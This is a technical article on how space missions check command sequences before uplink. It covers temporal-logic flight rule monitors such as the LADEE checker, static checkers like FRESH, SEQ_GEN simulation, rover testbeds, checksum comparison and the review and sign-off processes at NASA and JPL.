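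The rule that the spacecraft must turn to face the Sun within 30 minutes uses a hot state. After the command to turn, the monitor waits for a status report that the spacecraft is pointing at the Sun. Only a report within 30 minutes satisfies the rule. If the report comes late, the monitor ignores it, keeps waiting, and raises the error at the end of the trace. The delay makes little difference when checking a file on the ground, but an operator watching live data would want to know about the missed deadline at minute 31.

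The last of the eight rules allows only the changes between attitude control modes shown in a diagram. For example, a spacecraft in Sun-pointing mode has to pass through a coarse mode called DB3 before it enters the more precise DB2. The monitor has a weak state for each mode, which lists the permitted next modes. Barringer and colleagues include a sample log with commands to enter DB3, DB2, a mode called DVM, and DB3 again. Their list for DB2 does not include DVM, so the third command breaks the rule.

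### The LADEE checker

NASA used this approach in operations on LADEE, the Lunar Atmosphere and Dust Environment Explorer, which flew from September 2013 to April 2014. *A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft* (Kurklu and Havelund, 2020) describes the checker, which the team used throughout the mission. Kurklu translated 37 flight rules into TraceContract, and the team actively used 31 of them.

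LADEE's sequences suited the method because each was a trace, with tens or hundreds of commands at calendar times and no loops or conditional steps. Before a check, the operator chose which rules to apply and entered the spacecraft's expected state at the start of the sequence. Entering this state addresses the limitation of the MATLAB program. A monitor for the amplifier rule could likewise start with the amplifier set as already warm, avoiding a false alarm.

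Some of the rules hardly needed temporal logic. One monitor applied a mathematical formula to the arguments of a single command. Another kept track of a component's mode in an ordinary variable and raised an error if a command changed a certain value in the wrong mode. A third checked that operators activated each device within a set interval after powering it on. Kurklu had to build a table by hand to match each device's power command to its activation command, because no program could work out the pairs. Because Scala has tables built in, she could write one rule for all the devices instead of one for each.

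The activation rule also shows how a formalization can differ in meaning from the sentence it is based on. The prose, in the generic form that Kurklu and Havelund published, requires activation between a minimum and a maximum time after power-on. The monitor starts from the power command and requires an activation to follow, so it reports a violation if operators power on a device and never activate it, which the sentence doesn't clearly forbid. It also misses an activation with no power command before it, which the sentence presumably does forbid. A formula that starts from the activation and uses "once" to look back for a power command would catch that case.

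Kurklu and Havelund report that the hardest part was working out which command parameters corresponded to the terms in the prose rules, followed by finding programming patterns that worked. Coding errors in Scala were not an issue, and nobody reported a bug in TraceContract. They needed only state machines and ordinary code, and did not use the library's textbook temporal operators or its features for checking the past.

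When asked how often the checker found errors, the person responsible for command sequencing and verification on LADEE said "perhaps every other command sequencing cycle", which would be a lot on a mission with daily uploads. This is one person's recollection, without a count or any indication of how serious the errors were, and nobody ran a MATLAB checker on the same sequences for comparison. LADEE is good evidence that an operations team can rely on such a tool every day, but weaker evidence that the benefit came from the notation rather than from having any automatic checker.

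A misspelled command name can disable part of a rule without causing a crash or warning. One of the published listings contains such an error. The rule forbids activating one feature while another is shutting down, but half of the monitor looks for a command named "dispable x". Kurklu and Havelund probably introduced the misspelling when they replaced the mission's real command names with generic ones. In a working checker, that half of the monitor would never find a match, so every sequence would pass that half of the rule.

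### Checking live data, every path, and on board

Engineers had tried temporal logic on flight rules two decades before LADEE. In *Verifying command sequences for satellite systems*, Peters and Ramanna (1992) designed a checker in timed linear logic and illustrated it with TOPEX/Poseidon, an ocean-observing satellite. The checker would monitor real-time telemetry and, if it detected a violation, select a contingency plan for recovering from the error. The LADEE checker instead worked from the text of a sequence before uplink.

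LADEE's method depends on knowing when each command will run, which the text of an event-driven sequence doesn't specify. Suppose a sequence turns on the amplifier, runs a calibration that takes between 280 and 340 seconds, and then turns on the modulator. A simulation with a 310-second calibration would satisfy the amplifier rule. A model checker, which is a program that explores every run a model of the system allows, would also cover a 280-second calibration and find the violation.

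In *Improved modeling and validation of command sequences using a checkable sequence language*, Stone, Carter and colleagues (2012) at JPL used one language for the sequence, the spacecraft model and the flight rules, and applied it to rules and models from real missions. They aimed to cover more of the possible paths than simulation does, and perhaps to replace some simulation. A model checker can miss violations if its model is inaccurate. For example, if a real calibration can finish in 270 seconds but the model's minimum is 305, the checker will miss any violation that happens only when the calibration takes less than 305 seconds.

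Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, built a checker meant to run on the satellite. Earth-observation satellites typically receive new sequences only four to eight times a day. Onboard software that rearranged the sequence between contacts could add an urgent image or delete a cloudy one, but nobody on the ground would have checked the new version. Proving that this software is always safe would be very hard because it has to solve a scheduling problem, so Mussot and colleagues instead have a small, separate verifier accept or reject each sequence before it runs.

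They describe each piece of equipment as a state machine. The equipment stays in a steady state until it receives a command, and in a transient state for a fixed time. The modulator, for example, goes from off through a transient state to on, and the command to switch it on requires the amplifier to be on already. Giving the amplifier a 300-second transient state would be a natural way to add the warm-up rule. With that model, the verifier would reject the illustrative trace at 200 seconds, before the modulator command, because the amplifier could not accept a command to switch off while warming up. That is stricter than the flight rule, which doesn't forbid switching the amplifier off during warm-up.

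The verifier rejects any command that the equipment can't accept in its current state, whereas most TraceContract states ignore commands they don't list. A misspelled name in Mussot's model would probably block good sequences, so people would notice the mistake.

The model is short enough for satellite engineers to review. Three pages of requirements became two pages of model, and manually checking one against the other took a day. Software then translates the model into Lustre, a language for control systems, and the Lustre into several thousand lines of C. Compilers that others have verified or certified can do the translation from Lustre to C, but people still have to review the Lustre. The test case was the specification of a technology platform, not an operating satellite.

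### Mission-time logic

Much of the recent work uses mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL), in which time advances in whole steps, traces are finite, and every temporal operator has a first and last step. This suits a mission timeline, which has an end. Kosaian, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* that a NASA team working on the Lunar Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon, surveyed the available tools and chose this logic for the requirements of its vehicle management software. At the time, the team was also running a monitor called R2U2 to check operations on board and timelines on the ground.

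The standard version of the logic has only future operators, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It lacks "once" and "since", so an engineer has to restate the amplifier rule in terms of later steps. One way is to require that if the amplifier is off at any step, no modulator command may come at that step or in the next 300. With one-second steps, this gives the right result on the illustrative trace, because the amplifier is off at second 249 and the rule therefore forbids a modulator command before second 550. But the trace has to include a step from before the first command. Otherwise, an amplifier that goes on at the first step looks as if it had always been on.

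"Until" is also easy to misread. In most related logics, "amplifier on until modulator on, between 300 and 400 seconds from now" requires the amplifier to stay on from now. In mission-time logic, it has to stay on only from the start of the interval, so a trace in which the amplifier is off for the first 299 seconds and on at second 300 satisfies the formula if the modulator goes on at 301. Kosaian and colleagues point out this difference, as does *STLSat* (2026), which presents a tool for the closely related signal temporal logic. An engineer who learned the more common definition and uses a mission-time logic tool could write a rule that doesn't require the intended warm-up.

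Some tools help writers check what a formula permits. One of them, WEST, converts the formula into patterns that describe the acceptable traces, with 1 for true, 0 for false and S for either. For example, a two-step rule might say that if the amplifier is off at the first step, the modulator command may not come at either step. The patterns for this rule are `1S,SS` and `S0,S0`, where each pair gives the amplifier and then the modulator command at one step. The first pattern allows any trace that begins with the amplifier on, including one where the modulator command comes at that same step. This is the same gap at the start of the trace as before, but the patterns let an engineer see it without knowing any logic.

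In *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions*, Wang, Kosaian and Rozier (2025) used a computer proof assistant to prove that WEST's method is correct. They note that researchers have long regarded specification, the writing of the formulas, as the biggest bottleneck in formal methods. Kosaian and colleagues had used the same assistant to check earlier results about the logic and found several errors and gaps in the published proofs.

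Other tools test whether a set of rules is consistent by searching for any trace that satisfies all of them. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) tests one such tool on 63 sets of requirements adapted from NASA and Boeing projects. A team could use such a tool to find two rules that no sequence can obey together. This is difficult with TraceContract because its rules are Scala programs, which are much harder to analyze than formulas.

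Few tools for this kind of analysis accept "since" with time bounds. *MightyPPL* (2026) describes one and names only one other that handles a timed logic with past operators. An engineer who wants to write the amplifier rule in its most natural form and also test it against other rules still has few tools to choose from.

### What resists formalization

Rules about geometry are difficult because the commands don't contain the geometry. Whether an instrument will point into the Sun depends on the spacecraft's position, its starting orientation and the path of each turn, and a command may give only the final direction. Barringer and colleagues suggest leaving the Sun rule to a simulator. Mussot and colleagues leave pointing angles out of their model, so their verifier can check whether the satellite is in its Sun-pointing mode but not the angle between an instrument and the Sun. LADEE's mathematical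 rule partly avoided this problem, since a Scala program can calculate anything that depends only on a command's own arguments.

Another group of rules is easy to write but needs data that a command file lacks. An example is the rule against turning on an instrument while any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C. After a cold reading, the monitor treats a power-on command as an error until the same sensor recovers. It will accept every power-on command in a command file, because the file contains no readings. The checker therefore needs predicted temperatures from a model of the spacecraft. The team for GRAIL, NASA's lunar gravity mission, used modeling for some of its checks. Tech Briefs describes how modeling software turned sequences into a file of predicted events, which a script then tested for flight rule violations and dozens of other problems.

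Vague conditions are a different problem, because more data wouldn't settle them. The Sun-pointing rule requires the spacecraft to "acquire and maintain" its attitude, but the monitor stops after the first good report, so it checks only "acquire". To check "maintain", someone would have to decide how long the spacecraft must hold its attitude and how much wobble is acceptable. The rule on mode changes applies "under nominal flight operations", but the monitor omits this condition, so it would also flag a forbidden change during an emergency.

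The clearest case is a rule that no stored sequence may depend on timing finer than one second. In 2011, Barringer and colleagues had their monitor check that each command's deadline falls more than a second after its start time. LADEE had a rule with almost the same wording, but its check requires the start time to be a whole number of seconds and gives a warning instead of an error. A command that starts a quarter of a second after a whole second, with a deadline five seconds later, passes the first check and fails the second. A command that starts on a whole second, with a deadline half a second later, fails the first and passes the second. Havelund and Kurklu worked on both versions. The engineers who wrote the rule probably cared whether the sequence would still work if a command ran a second late, which neither check tests directly.

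## Checking a sequence on the ground: rule checkers, simulators and testbeds

Before a mission team sends a sequence, it can check the text of the commands, simulate their effects, and run them on flight-like hardware on Earth. The slower and more expensive checks find faults that the quick ones can't. This section follows an example sequence for the spacecraft with the Ka-band amplifier through these checks in order. The sequence turns on the amplifier, waits for it to warm up, turns on the modulator and sends the day's data to Earth.

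### Checking commands one at a time

The quickest checks run while the operator types. NASA missions share software called AMMOS (the Advanced Multi-Mission Operations System), which includes a sequence editor called SeqDev. NASA AMMOS's *Sequence Editor* explains that the operator first chooses a command dictionary, a file that defines the mission's commands and their arguments. SeqDev underlines mistakes in red and does not generate the file that other tools need until the operator corrects them.

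*Command Errors* lists five checks of this kind. The command must exist, the mission must have approved it for use, and it must have the right number of arguments, each of the right type and within the permitted range. Because these checks are easy to run and rarely give a wrong answer, *Command Errors* recommends running them on every file as early as possible. In the example, they would catch a misspelled modulator command or an impossible data rate, but not a modulator command that comes 240 seconds after the amplifier command instead of 300, because each command is valid on its own.

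### Filtering the flight rules

FRESH (Flight Rule Evaluation Script Helper), a static checker from JPL, tests the text of a sequence against flight rules. According to its documentation, a program can check nearly every rule, at least partly, with one of three patterns.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Do not send command X in condition Y | Do not fire the main thrusters in fine point mode |
| Do not send command X with arguments Y in condition Z | Do not command a turn toward the Sun while the instrument covers are open |
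| Do not send command X within Y seconds before or after command Z in condition W | Do not turn on the Ka modulator within 300 seconds after the amplifier |

A program can easily find commands and arguments in a long file, while a person finds the search exhausting. Detecting a rare condition may take a lot of code, but the person on shift usually knows whether the spacecraft is in safe mode or whether something odd happened that day. FRESH therefore settles the rules it can from the commands alone and leaves the others to people. For example, if the day's files never turn on the modulator, they can't break any rule about turning it on, so nobody has to consider the conditions.

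JPL reports in FRESH's documentation that a strong setup reduces thousands of rules to a list, often of about 20 to 50, for people to judge. The documentation does not tie this figure to a particular mission or give the rate at which FRESH wrongly clears rules. Those errors matter because people never review the rules that FRESH clears.

*Command Errors* describes the trade-off in terms of recall, the share of real errors that a check finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. When an error could have serious consequences, teams favor recall and accept more false warnings. Operators then have to judge many harmless warnings and may start to dismiss familiar ones without looking. Around a flight software update on Curiosity, a check warned that the team had written some sequences for the wrong software version. The warnings were false until the rover switched versions.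 They then became correct, but an operator used to dismissing them could easily have done so again.

The same document recommends including a result besides pass and fail for cases where a check found the command but could not test the condition. Otherwise, the program has to report an untested rule as either satisfied or broken.

FRESH does not simulate, and it reads time stamps in only one sequence at a time. If an operator put the amplifier command in one sequence and the modulator command in another that runs in parallel, FRESH could not measure the gap between them. In event-driven sequences it may have no time stamps to compare. JPL advises teams on missions with event-driven sequences to use the timing pattern with care or not at all.

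The timing pattern can also fail to catch a missing command. It restricts how soon the modulator may turn on after the amplifier, so a sequence that never turns on the amplifier satisfies it. To catch this, the team would have to add a rule against turning on the modulator while the amplifier is off, and the checker or a person would have to know the amplifier's state to apply it.

Some of the commands that will run may be in reused sequences already on board rather than in the files the team is about to send, so a checker has to include the text of those sequences too. JPL's *Teamtools Studio Seq* describes a software library with code for tracking which sequences are on a spacecraft, or will be at a given time.

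Missions differ in how much of this work they have automated. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, its ground software checked about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules automatically, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. They describe the rest as heavily manual, with each team working separately and some rules hastily written. FRESH's documentation lists support for Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, and for the Earth-observing radar satellite NISAR, but only a prototype for Perseverance.

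### Simulating the commands

SEQ_GEN, the JPL program that expands requests into commands, also predicts what those commands will do. Salcedo and Starbird explain that each project supplies its own model of the spacecraft. Engineers list the states that matter, such as whether the amplifier is on and how much power the spacecraft is using. For each command, they write a short piece of code describing how it changes those states. SEQ_GEN then applies the changes in time order. This is a discrete-event simulation, in which the state changes only when an event occurs. A command can also schedule an effect for later.

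The simulation can include events that nobody commands. SEQ_GEN reads files that list when the spacecraft is in view of Deep Space Network antennas, what data rate the radio link should support, and when a planet will block the signal. In the example, engineers could write a rule that flags any transmission planned for a time when the spacecraft is behind Mars, a problem they could not find by checking the text of the sequence alone.

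SEQ_GEN also merges files from different team members into one timeline. People usually write their parts separately, and *Command Errors* cautions that the skeleton plan they share is usually informal and does not guarantee that individually sound parts will work together. Once SEQ_GEN has merged the files, it can compare an amplifier command from one author with a modulator command from another.

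Engineers write flight rules as true-or-false expressions about the modeled states. SEQ_GEN has eight types of rule, which differ in what counts as a violation. Depending on the type, the expression may violate the rule by becoming true at all, staying true too long, or becoming true too many times. Another type reports a violation if the expression becomes true before some other state has lasted long enough. This type fits the amplifier rule, because the modulator must not turn on until the amplifier has been on continuously for 300 seconds. SEQ_GEN would therefore catch the interrupted warm-up in the earlier trace.

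The main record of the simulation is the predicted events file, a time-ordered list of the commands, the state changes they cause and any rule violations.

The predictions are only as complete as the project's model, and a project can leave anything out. With no models, SEQ_GEN produces only a list of commands in time order. Salcedo and Starbird present this flexibility as an advantage, since an attitude control engineer can use a detailed model of pointing and ignore the cameras. But two people who use different models can run the same sequence through SEQ_GEN and get different warnings.

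The contents list of JPL's *SEQ_GEN Category A D8.0 User's Guide* (2002), written for the Cassini mission, has a "modeled flight rules" heading for most of the spacecraft's subsystems, from the radio to the Huygens probe, but not for the radar. Cassini's staff had to check any rule that the program did not model by some other means. The project issued ten versions of the guide between January 1997 and May 2002, so adapting the program was ongoing work.

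### Scripts that check the simulation

Some teams wrote further programs to check SEQ_GEN's output. The GRAIL team ran its script immediately after each simulation, before doing more work on the sequence. According to Software Tech Briefs (2013), the script checked flight rules, the content and order of commands, resource limits and "modeling boundary consistency", which presumably means that each simulation has to start in the state in which the previous one ended. A mismatch would make every later prediction doubtful, even if the sequence broke no rule.

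The corresponding script for NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter performs more than 50 checks. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2008), some are fully automatic, and others only summarize data for a person to inspect. GRAIL's developers wanted to keep users active in the process, and their script set out the criteria and assumptions behind each check so that the team could use it as a manual checklist. Both accounts claim that the scripts save labor, but neither reports how many errors they found or missed.

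*Command Errors* argues that no fixed set of checks can establish whether a sequence does what its author wanted, so the author has to run it somewhere safe and look at the results. For example, a sequence that retransmitted the previous day's data could obey every flight rule and stay within every resource limit. The author would notice the mistake only by looking at which data the simulated spacecraft sent.

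### Newer simulators

SEQ_GEN traces back to a 1971 Mars orbiter and is still in use. NASA AMMOS's *AMMOS Product List* (2026) describes how it works with newer tools. Planners use PlanDev to build and simulate a plan of activities, and PlanDev can also expand the plan into commands. Operators edit the commands in SeqDev. SeqGen, as the list spells it, then combines the sequences, simulates them and checks them against flight rules. NASA AMMOS's *PlanDev & SeqDev Naming* explains that the PlanDev team changed the tool's name from Aerie as more missions joined.

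When a plan breaks a flight rule, PlanDev displays a warning, but its simulator and automatic scheduler continue regardless, according to NASA AMMOS's *Scheduling & Constraints*. SeqDev, in contrast, produces no output when a command is malformed. The difference is reasonable because a malformed command is never acceptable, whereas a broken rule might have a waiver, but it means that someone has to read PlanDev's warnings.

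NASA AMMOS's *ADR-0100* records a plan to connect SeqDev to each mission's own static checkers and simulators, which would let an operator write, check and simulate a sequence in one program. FRESH's documentation recommends JPL's Teamtools library for rules with complicated timing, but JPL describes the library's simulation engine as "fairly modest" and suitable only for relatively simple simulations.

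Perseverance's engineers compared SEQ_GEN with running the rover's own flight software on computers on the ground. They needed a faithful version of the software to check complete command loads, so they built a simulator called SSIM. Engineers no longer have to describe separately how the flight software will respond to each command, because SSIM runs nearly the same code as the rover. They still have to model the power supply, the temperature and the ground under the wheels.

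Speed was a serious concern because the mission had planned for a five-hour timeline, and a slow check may leave no time to correct the errors it finds. Four months before landing, the team still needed at least two hours just to package a command load for uplink, and had to repeat the packaging after every change. By landing, the team could simulate the whole command load within the daily planning shift.

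A ground test that runs the real software can still miss a fault that appears only occasionally. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) describes a known bug in Perseverance's driving software that had a low chance of occurring on any drive. It occurred several times on Mars before a software update in autumn 2021 corrected it. If such a bug affected 2% of drives, a single simulation would have a 98% chance of missing it, even if the simulator copied the rover perfectly.

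For rover drives, simulating the terrain matters as much as simulating the software. According to Tech Briefs, Curiosity's drivers plan movements in a three-dimensional display of the surface, while a live connection to SEQ_GEN supplies estimates of time, power and temperature. Drivers may simulate a complicated maneuver up to 20 times, according to Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet*. R&D World reports that engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in a simulation for drives that an AI model had planned for Perseverance.

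### When a sequence needs a testbed

Curiosity's team trusts its ordinary tools to check and simulate simpler activities. Denison and Maimone call riskier activities that don't fit into a planning shift "strategic". The team runs many of these on a testbed, which is flight-like hardware on Earth that runs the flight software and the sequence. The project has several testbeds, each suited to different kinds of test, and the team chooses one at the start.

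Real hardware can reveal effects that nobody thought to put into a simulator. For example, a drill cutting real rock may meet resistance that no programmer specified. But the team has to get the hardware into the right condition for the test, which can take more work than the sequence itself.

In one case, the team had updated a sequence that withdraws the drill after a fault leaves the bit stuck inside a rock. To test it, they added a command that mimicked a fault to an existing drilling sequence, ran that sequence until the drilling stopped, and then started the recovery. The test involved many sequences, although only one was new.

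Testbeds differ from the rover on Mars in ways that affect the commands:

- Curiosity's electricity comes from a generator that uses the heat of radioactive decay, and the testbed has a different power source. A sequence that sets power parameters after drilling therefore needs different values on Earth.
- The testbed's arm has the same model of force sensor as the rover's, but the one installed there gives poorer measurements. Two sequences that adjust the sensor's settings need different values as a result.
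- One sequence reduces the strength of the drill's hammering if the bit advances faster than a set speed. The team couldn't reliably supply a rock that would trigger this response, so the sequence went untested.

For the power supply and the force sensor, the team tests a sequence in which some values differ from those it sends. Confidence in the test then depends on an engineer's judgment that the changed values don't matter for anything else. For the hammering sequence, reviewers read the commands instead of testing them. Denison and Maimone report that the team allows this only when a sequence is simple enough to inspect and earlier tests or flight data support the approach.

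### Proving that the tested sequence is the one sent

A test is useful only if the team sends the sequence that it tested. On the Spirit rover, a simple record-keeping mistake once prevented this. On sol 1237, planners sent three arm sequences but forgot to mark their names as used in the team's database. For sol 1238, different planners wrote new arm sequences under the same names. To save uplink capacity, the delivery software rejected any sequence whose name was already on board, so it never delivered the new ones, and the rover ran the previous sol's sequences again.

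The rerun caused no damage because a minor error on sol 1237 had left the arm in a state that blocked further movement. Without that error, the arm would have repeated the previous sol's movements regardless of what was now in front of it. Checking the new sequences more thoroughly would have made no difference, because they were never transmitted.

The engineers who analyzed the results were also misled. Spirit reported only the name and line number of each command it ran, to save downlink capacity. Ground software filled in the details from the files prepared for that sol, so the reports described commands the rover had never received.

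Checks for damaged files, such as the one JPL's F Prime software makes before running a sequence, would not have helped because the old sequences were intact.

Because of this incident, engineers designed Curiosity to report a checksum for each sequence. The checksum excludes the file's header, so files with identical commands have the same checksum even if their version numbers differ. Changing a single argument almost always changes the checksum.

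The calculation uses MD5, a standard method that turns any file into a 16-byte number. Curiosity keeps only the first 4 bytes, which allow about 4.3 billion values, because the engineers couldn't easily fit more into the telemetry. Flight version numbers run from 0 to 4095, and even if the team used all 4,096 versions of one sequence, the chance that any two had the same checksum would be only about 0.2%.

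Version numbers are less dependable because people have to assign them correctly. Each version on the ground also has a letter, which the rover never receives. If an engineer changes a sequence from version 1a to 1b during testing, the rover reports both as version 1, and only the checksum distinguishes them.

The checksum would have cleared up the confusing reports from Spirit, but reporting it afterward would not have stopped the rerun. To prevent a mistake, the team has to compare contents before uplink. Denison and Maimone describe a program, SENDIT, that does this for activities that have gone through a testbed.

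The testbeds run flight software, so they report checksums too. SENDIT collects the checksum of every sequence that ran during a test. It then compiles the versions stored in the flight database and calculates their checksums, since the value can change with the version of flight software. Finally, it compares both sets with the list of sequences in the activity's documentation. The report takes seconds to produce and highlights three main mistakes:

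- The team delivered a sequence that differs from the one it tested.
- The test used a sequence that the activity's documentation leaves out.
- The documentation lists a sequence that never ran in the test.

The last mistake is easy to make with conditional sequences, whose next step depends on an event or state detected on board. The whole activity can succeed in the testbed even if one of its branches never runs.

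Many of SENDIT's warnings are harmless. It correctly flags the drilling sequence with the deliberate fault, the power sequence and the force sensor sequences, but their testbed versions are meant to differ. It also flags old sequences that an engineer mentioned in the documentation only as background. The team therefore writes an explanation of each warning for the reviewers. As with FRESH, people must decide which mismatches matter, and a reviewer who expects a mismatch could overlook an unintended change in the same file.

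Denison and Maimone suggest keeping a list of sequences altered for the testbed, so that SENDIT could warn the team if someone delivered one for flight. They say the lack of such a list has caused no problem so far. They also say the program finds issues much earlier and saves a good deal of checking time, but they give no counts. By 2025, only Curiosity and Perseverance had flight software that computed these checksums.

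### Wrong starting states and wrong models

The team has to predict the starting state for a simulation, because the spacecraft may still have hours of commands to run when planning begins. If the amplifier sequence begins with less battery charge than predicted, the simulation may show enough power for the transmission when there isn't enough. *Command Errors* lists a change in the predicted state as one reason teams alter approved sequences. The team then has to decide which checks to repeat, and a small, easily located change may justify skipping some of them.

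Errors can also pass from one simulation to the next. SEQ_GEN writes a file of final conditions, which a team can use as the starting point for its next sequence. If the first simulation wrongly leaves a heater off, the next one starts with the same mistake, which carries forward until somebody compares the prediction with telemetry. Perseverance's simulator reduces this problem by starting from state data that the rover sends down. AMMOS includes a program that tracks the parameter values in a spacecraft's memory and compares them with predictions.

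Even with an accurate starting state, a simulation can give the wrong result if its model of the surroundings is wrong. On sol 548, Perseverance's team planned a 200-meter drive across ground that the rover had crossed four months earlier. After 20 meters, the rover stopped on a sandy ripple because it measured 65.5% wheel slip, above the drivers' limit of 60%. At that level of slip, it moved only about a third as far as its wheels should have carried it. It had slipped much less on the earlier crossing.

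The team allowed up to 90% slip on sol 551, but a separate limit on average slip stopped the rover when the average reached 78% over 1.5 meters. On sol 555 they reset all the slip limits using the new data. The rover crossed the ripple, with slip peaking at 78%, and completed a 237-meter drive.

Here the ground team's prediction was wrong, but the rover enforced a limit that stopped the drive before the error became serious. Perseverance checks for dozens of faults eight times a second as it moves. Its drivers use terrain data and simulated drives to adjust some of the limits, such as the maximum tilt, that stop the rover if the simulation proves wrong.

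Of Perseverance's first 169 planned drives, 148 finished successfully, 15 ended in unexpected faults, and 6 never started because of problems unrelated to driving, according to Verma and colleagues. Some of the faults came from the known software bug, and others may have been impossible to predict from the available data, so they don't prove that the ground checks were careless. Even a team with good simulators and recent images should expect some drives to go differently on Mars.

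Passing several checks is weaker evidence if some of them rely on the same wrong number. Suppose the amplifier tube needs 400 seconds to warm up when the spacecraft is very cold. The flight rule requires only 300 seconds, so FRESH checks for a 300-second wait. The engineer who wrote the SEQ_GEN model took the figure from the rule, so the simulated amplifier is also ready after 300 seconds. In a testbed at room temperature, a real tube warms up in 250 seconds. A sequence that waits 300 seconds would pass all three checks but start transmitting 100 seconds too early.

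## Who approves a command: review meetings and sign-off

After the ground checks, missions usually split among several people the decision of whether the predictions, warnings and test reports justify sending a sequence to the spacecraft. For the Ka-band sequence, a communications engineer might study the commands and the simulation results, and an operations lead might accept the file for use. On the day of transmission, a controller might confirm that nothing relevant has changed, and an operator then sends the file.

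### Reviewing, approving, authorizing and sending

*Mission Assurance Practices for Satellite Operations* (Childers, 2013) describes this division of work for American satellite programs. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US military on space systems, produced the guide with contributions from several satellite builders. The guide treats planning a command and executing it as two processes, each with its own checks.

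| Step | Question | Who usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Will these commands do what the team wants without causing harm? | Subject experts and operators |
| Approval | May the mission use this file? | A shift lead, manager or board, depending on the risk |
| Authorization to transmit | Should the file go now, during this contact? | Someone other than the sender |
| Transmission | Is the right file going to the right spacecraft? | The operator at the console |

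The approver's rank depends on the type of command. According to Childers, the operations lead on shift may approve a normal sequence. A new sequence to deal with a fault may need the consent of two boards, one that handles anomalies and one that controls changes to operating procedures. For all but the most routine work, at least two knowledgeable people should verify the commands beforehand and record that they did so.

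Authorization to transmit is a separate step because an approved file can become wrong before anyone sends it, and because operators sometimes fill in values at the last minute. Childers recommends that an independent person check and approve the commands in real time. For critical commands, two people should confirm that the correct one is about to be sent. If software sends a series of commands automatically, nobody can check each one before it is sent, so Childers suggests having two people approve the whole series before it starts.

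The equipment can also keep these roles apart. In *Re-engineering the Multimission Command System at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory*, Alexander, Biesiadecki and colleagues describe JPL's arrangement in the mid-1990s. A central operations team controlled the secure connection to the Deep Space Network and allocated it to a project's controllers after making sure it was clean. The network held each file until the transfer proved complete, and the controller could queue it for the spacecraft only after that.

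Engineers originally needed the secure interface for transmitting command files even to reformat one. JPL changed this so that they could prepare files offline and would need the interface only to transmit them. An engineer could therefore write a valid command file without being able to send it.

Reviewing a command's text can't prevent every mistake made at the console. Childers mentions a command that went to the wrong satellite because an operator used the wrong console. The command itself may have been correct, so a review might not have caught the error.

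### Two meetings for one command file

JPL's Mars Observer, an orbiter launched in 1992 to map the planet, had separate meetings for approving a file and for approving its transmission. Brooks and Torgerson, in *Increases in Efficiency and Enhancements to the Mars Observer Non-stored Commanding Process*, describe how the mission handled commands that an instrument would execute as soon as they arrived:

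1. A science team, working from its home institution, placed a command file in the project's database. With it went a request stating the purpose of the commands, the preferred time of transmission and, if there were several files, their order.
2. The science team notified its representative at JPL, and a planning meeting considered the request.
3. Staff confirmed that the file named a valid instrument and valid command codes. They merged it with the spacecraft commands that would carry it to the instrument, and then converted it to binary. Different people did each step, and others inspected the results by hand.
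4. A "command conference" met to approve the finished file.
5. Staff installed the approved file in the database.
6. A second conference met to approve its "radiation", JPL's word for transmission.
7. The mission control team sent the file.

The meetings were for signing off the quality checks, agreeing on a time with mission control and telling the rest of the flight team what was about to happen. Managers examined the purpose of the commands and the accuracy of the request. They also checked that the commands were "non-interactive", meaning they wouldn't disturb the rest of the spacecraft. The few instrument commands that could sharply increase power use went through a stricter process.

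This took a lot of work for commands that were mostly harmless. Each request generated 10 to 20 pages. The team expected up to six requests a day once mapping began, and calculated that these would take 34 work-hours a day, or nearly six hours per request, and produce 120 items of paperwork.

IBEX, the NASA satellite mission whose approval checklist includes timing limits like those in flight rules, handles much of this by email. The completed checklist for one orbit in June 2020 shows what the reviewer had to work with. The package included predicted orbital events, a list of planned radio contacts, the science team's request, a merged listing of the commands and a report of any constraint violations. The reviewer then had to answer questions such as these:

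- Did the software build the command file from the current inputs?
- Does the commanded pointing direction match the one in the science team's request?
- Does every radio contact have its five required commands, and does any contact repeat one from the previous file?
- Does a maneuver overlap with an eclipse?

The last item is the violations report. A reviewer with a question about it replies to everyone on the approval email. In this case, one person initialed 16 of the 19 sections on June 1 and marked the other three not applicable. The form records the exact names and versions of the two approved files, whose first command was due to run on June 25.

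Orbit predictions can change over those 24 days, and according to the checklist, eclipse times may move as the predictions improve. If the satellite's pointing later drifted so far that the planned instrument shutdown would come too late, the team would need a replacement file. The science operations center would write a new request, and the mission operations center would build the commands. Both centers and the mission operations manager would have to approve the new file before upload.

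### Curiosity's two routes

Curiosity's team writes and checks ordinary activities within the daily planning shift and reserves its longest approval process for activities that it can't check adequately in a day. The engineer who merges the day's sequences can keep one out of the plan by marking it "descoped" if the team might use it later, or "rejected" if nobody should ever use it.

A new drilling method or a flight software update takes the longer route. The project first names an activity lead, who manages the work and answers other people's questions about it. Denison and Maimone list eight steps:

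1. Several team members agree on the basic structure of the activity and choose a testbed.
2. The team designs the activity and starts a numbered record for it.
3. Engineers write the sequences and a test procedure, which colleagues may review.
4. The team runs the test.
5. The activity lead analyzes the test data and annotates it to show that the activity works.
6. The team completes the record.
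7. The engineering team reviews the record and test data internally.
8. The lead obtains any final approvals, which vary with the activity. Complex activities often need the consent of the project manager and the mission manager, at a larger review.

Some steps overlap, and the team often has to repeat them. The record contains an overview of the activity, a list of its sequences, and the results of simulations and tests. It also contains instructions for the planners who will schedule the activity and the engineers who will judge the results. Before final approval, the lead must deliver every sequence to the flight database, which freezes its contents.

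After final approval, a planning group still has to find a suitable date for the activity. The team on shift that day retrieves the approved versions and checks that the plan meets the conditions in the record. If the activity is especially complicated or risky, the lead joins the shift. If the team discovers during the shift that the record omits a necessary sequence, the activity will probably miss its slot and have to go through the reviews again and wait for a new date.

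The record numbers had passed 1,100 when the mission was 12 years old. If the numbering started at one, the project has opened fewer than 100 records a year, while the rover has run more than 6,000 unique sequences a year. One record can cover dozens of sequences, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but full reviews still seem to be the exception.

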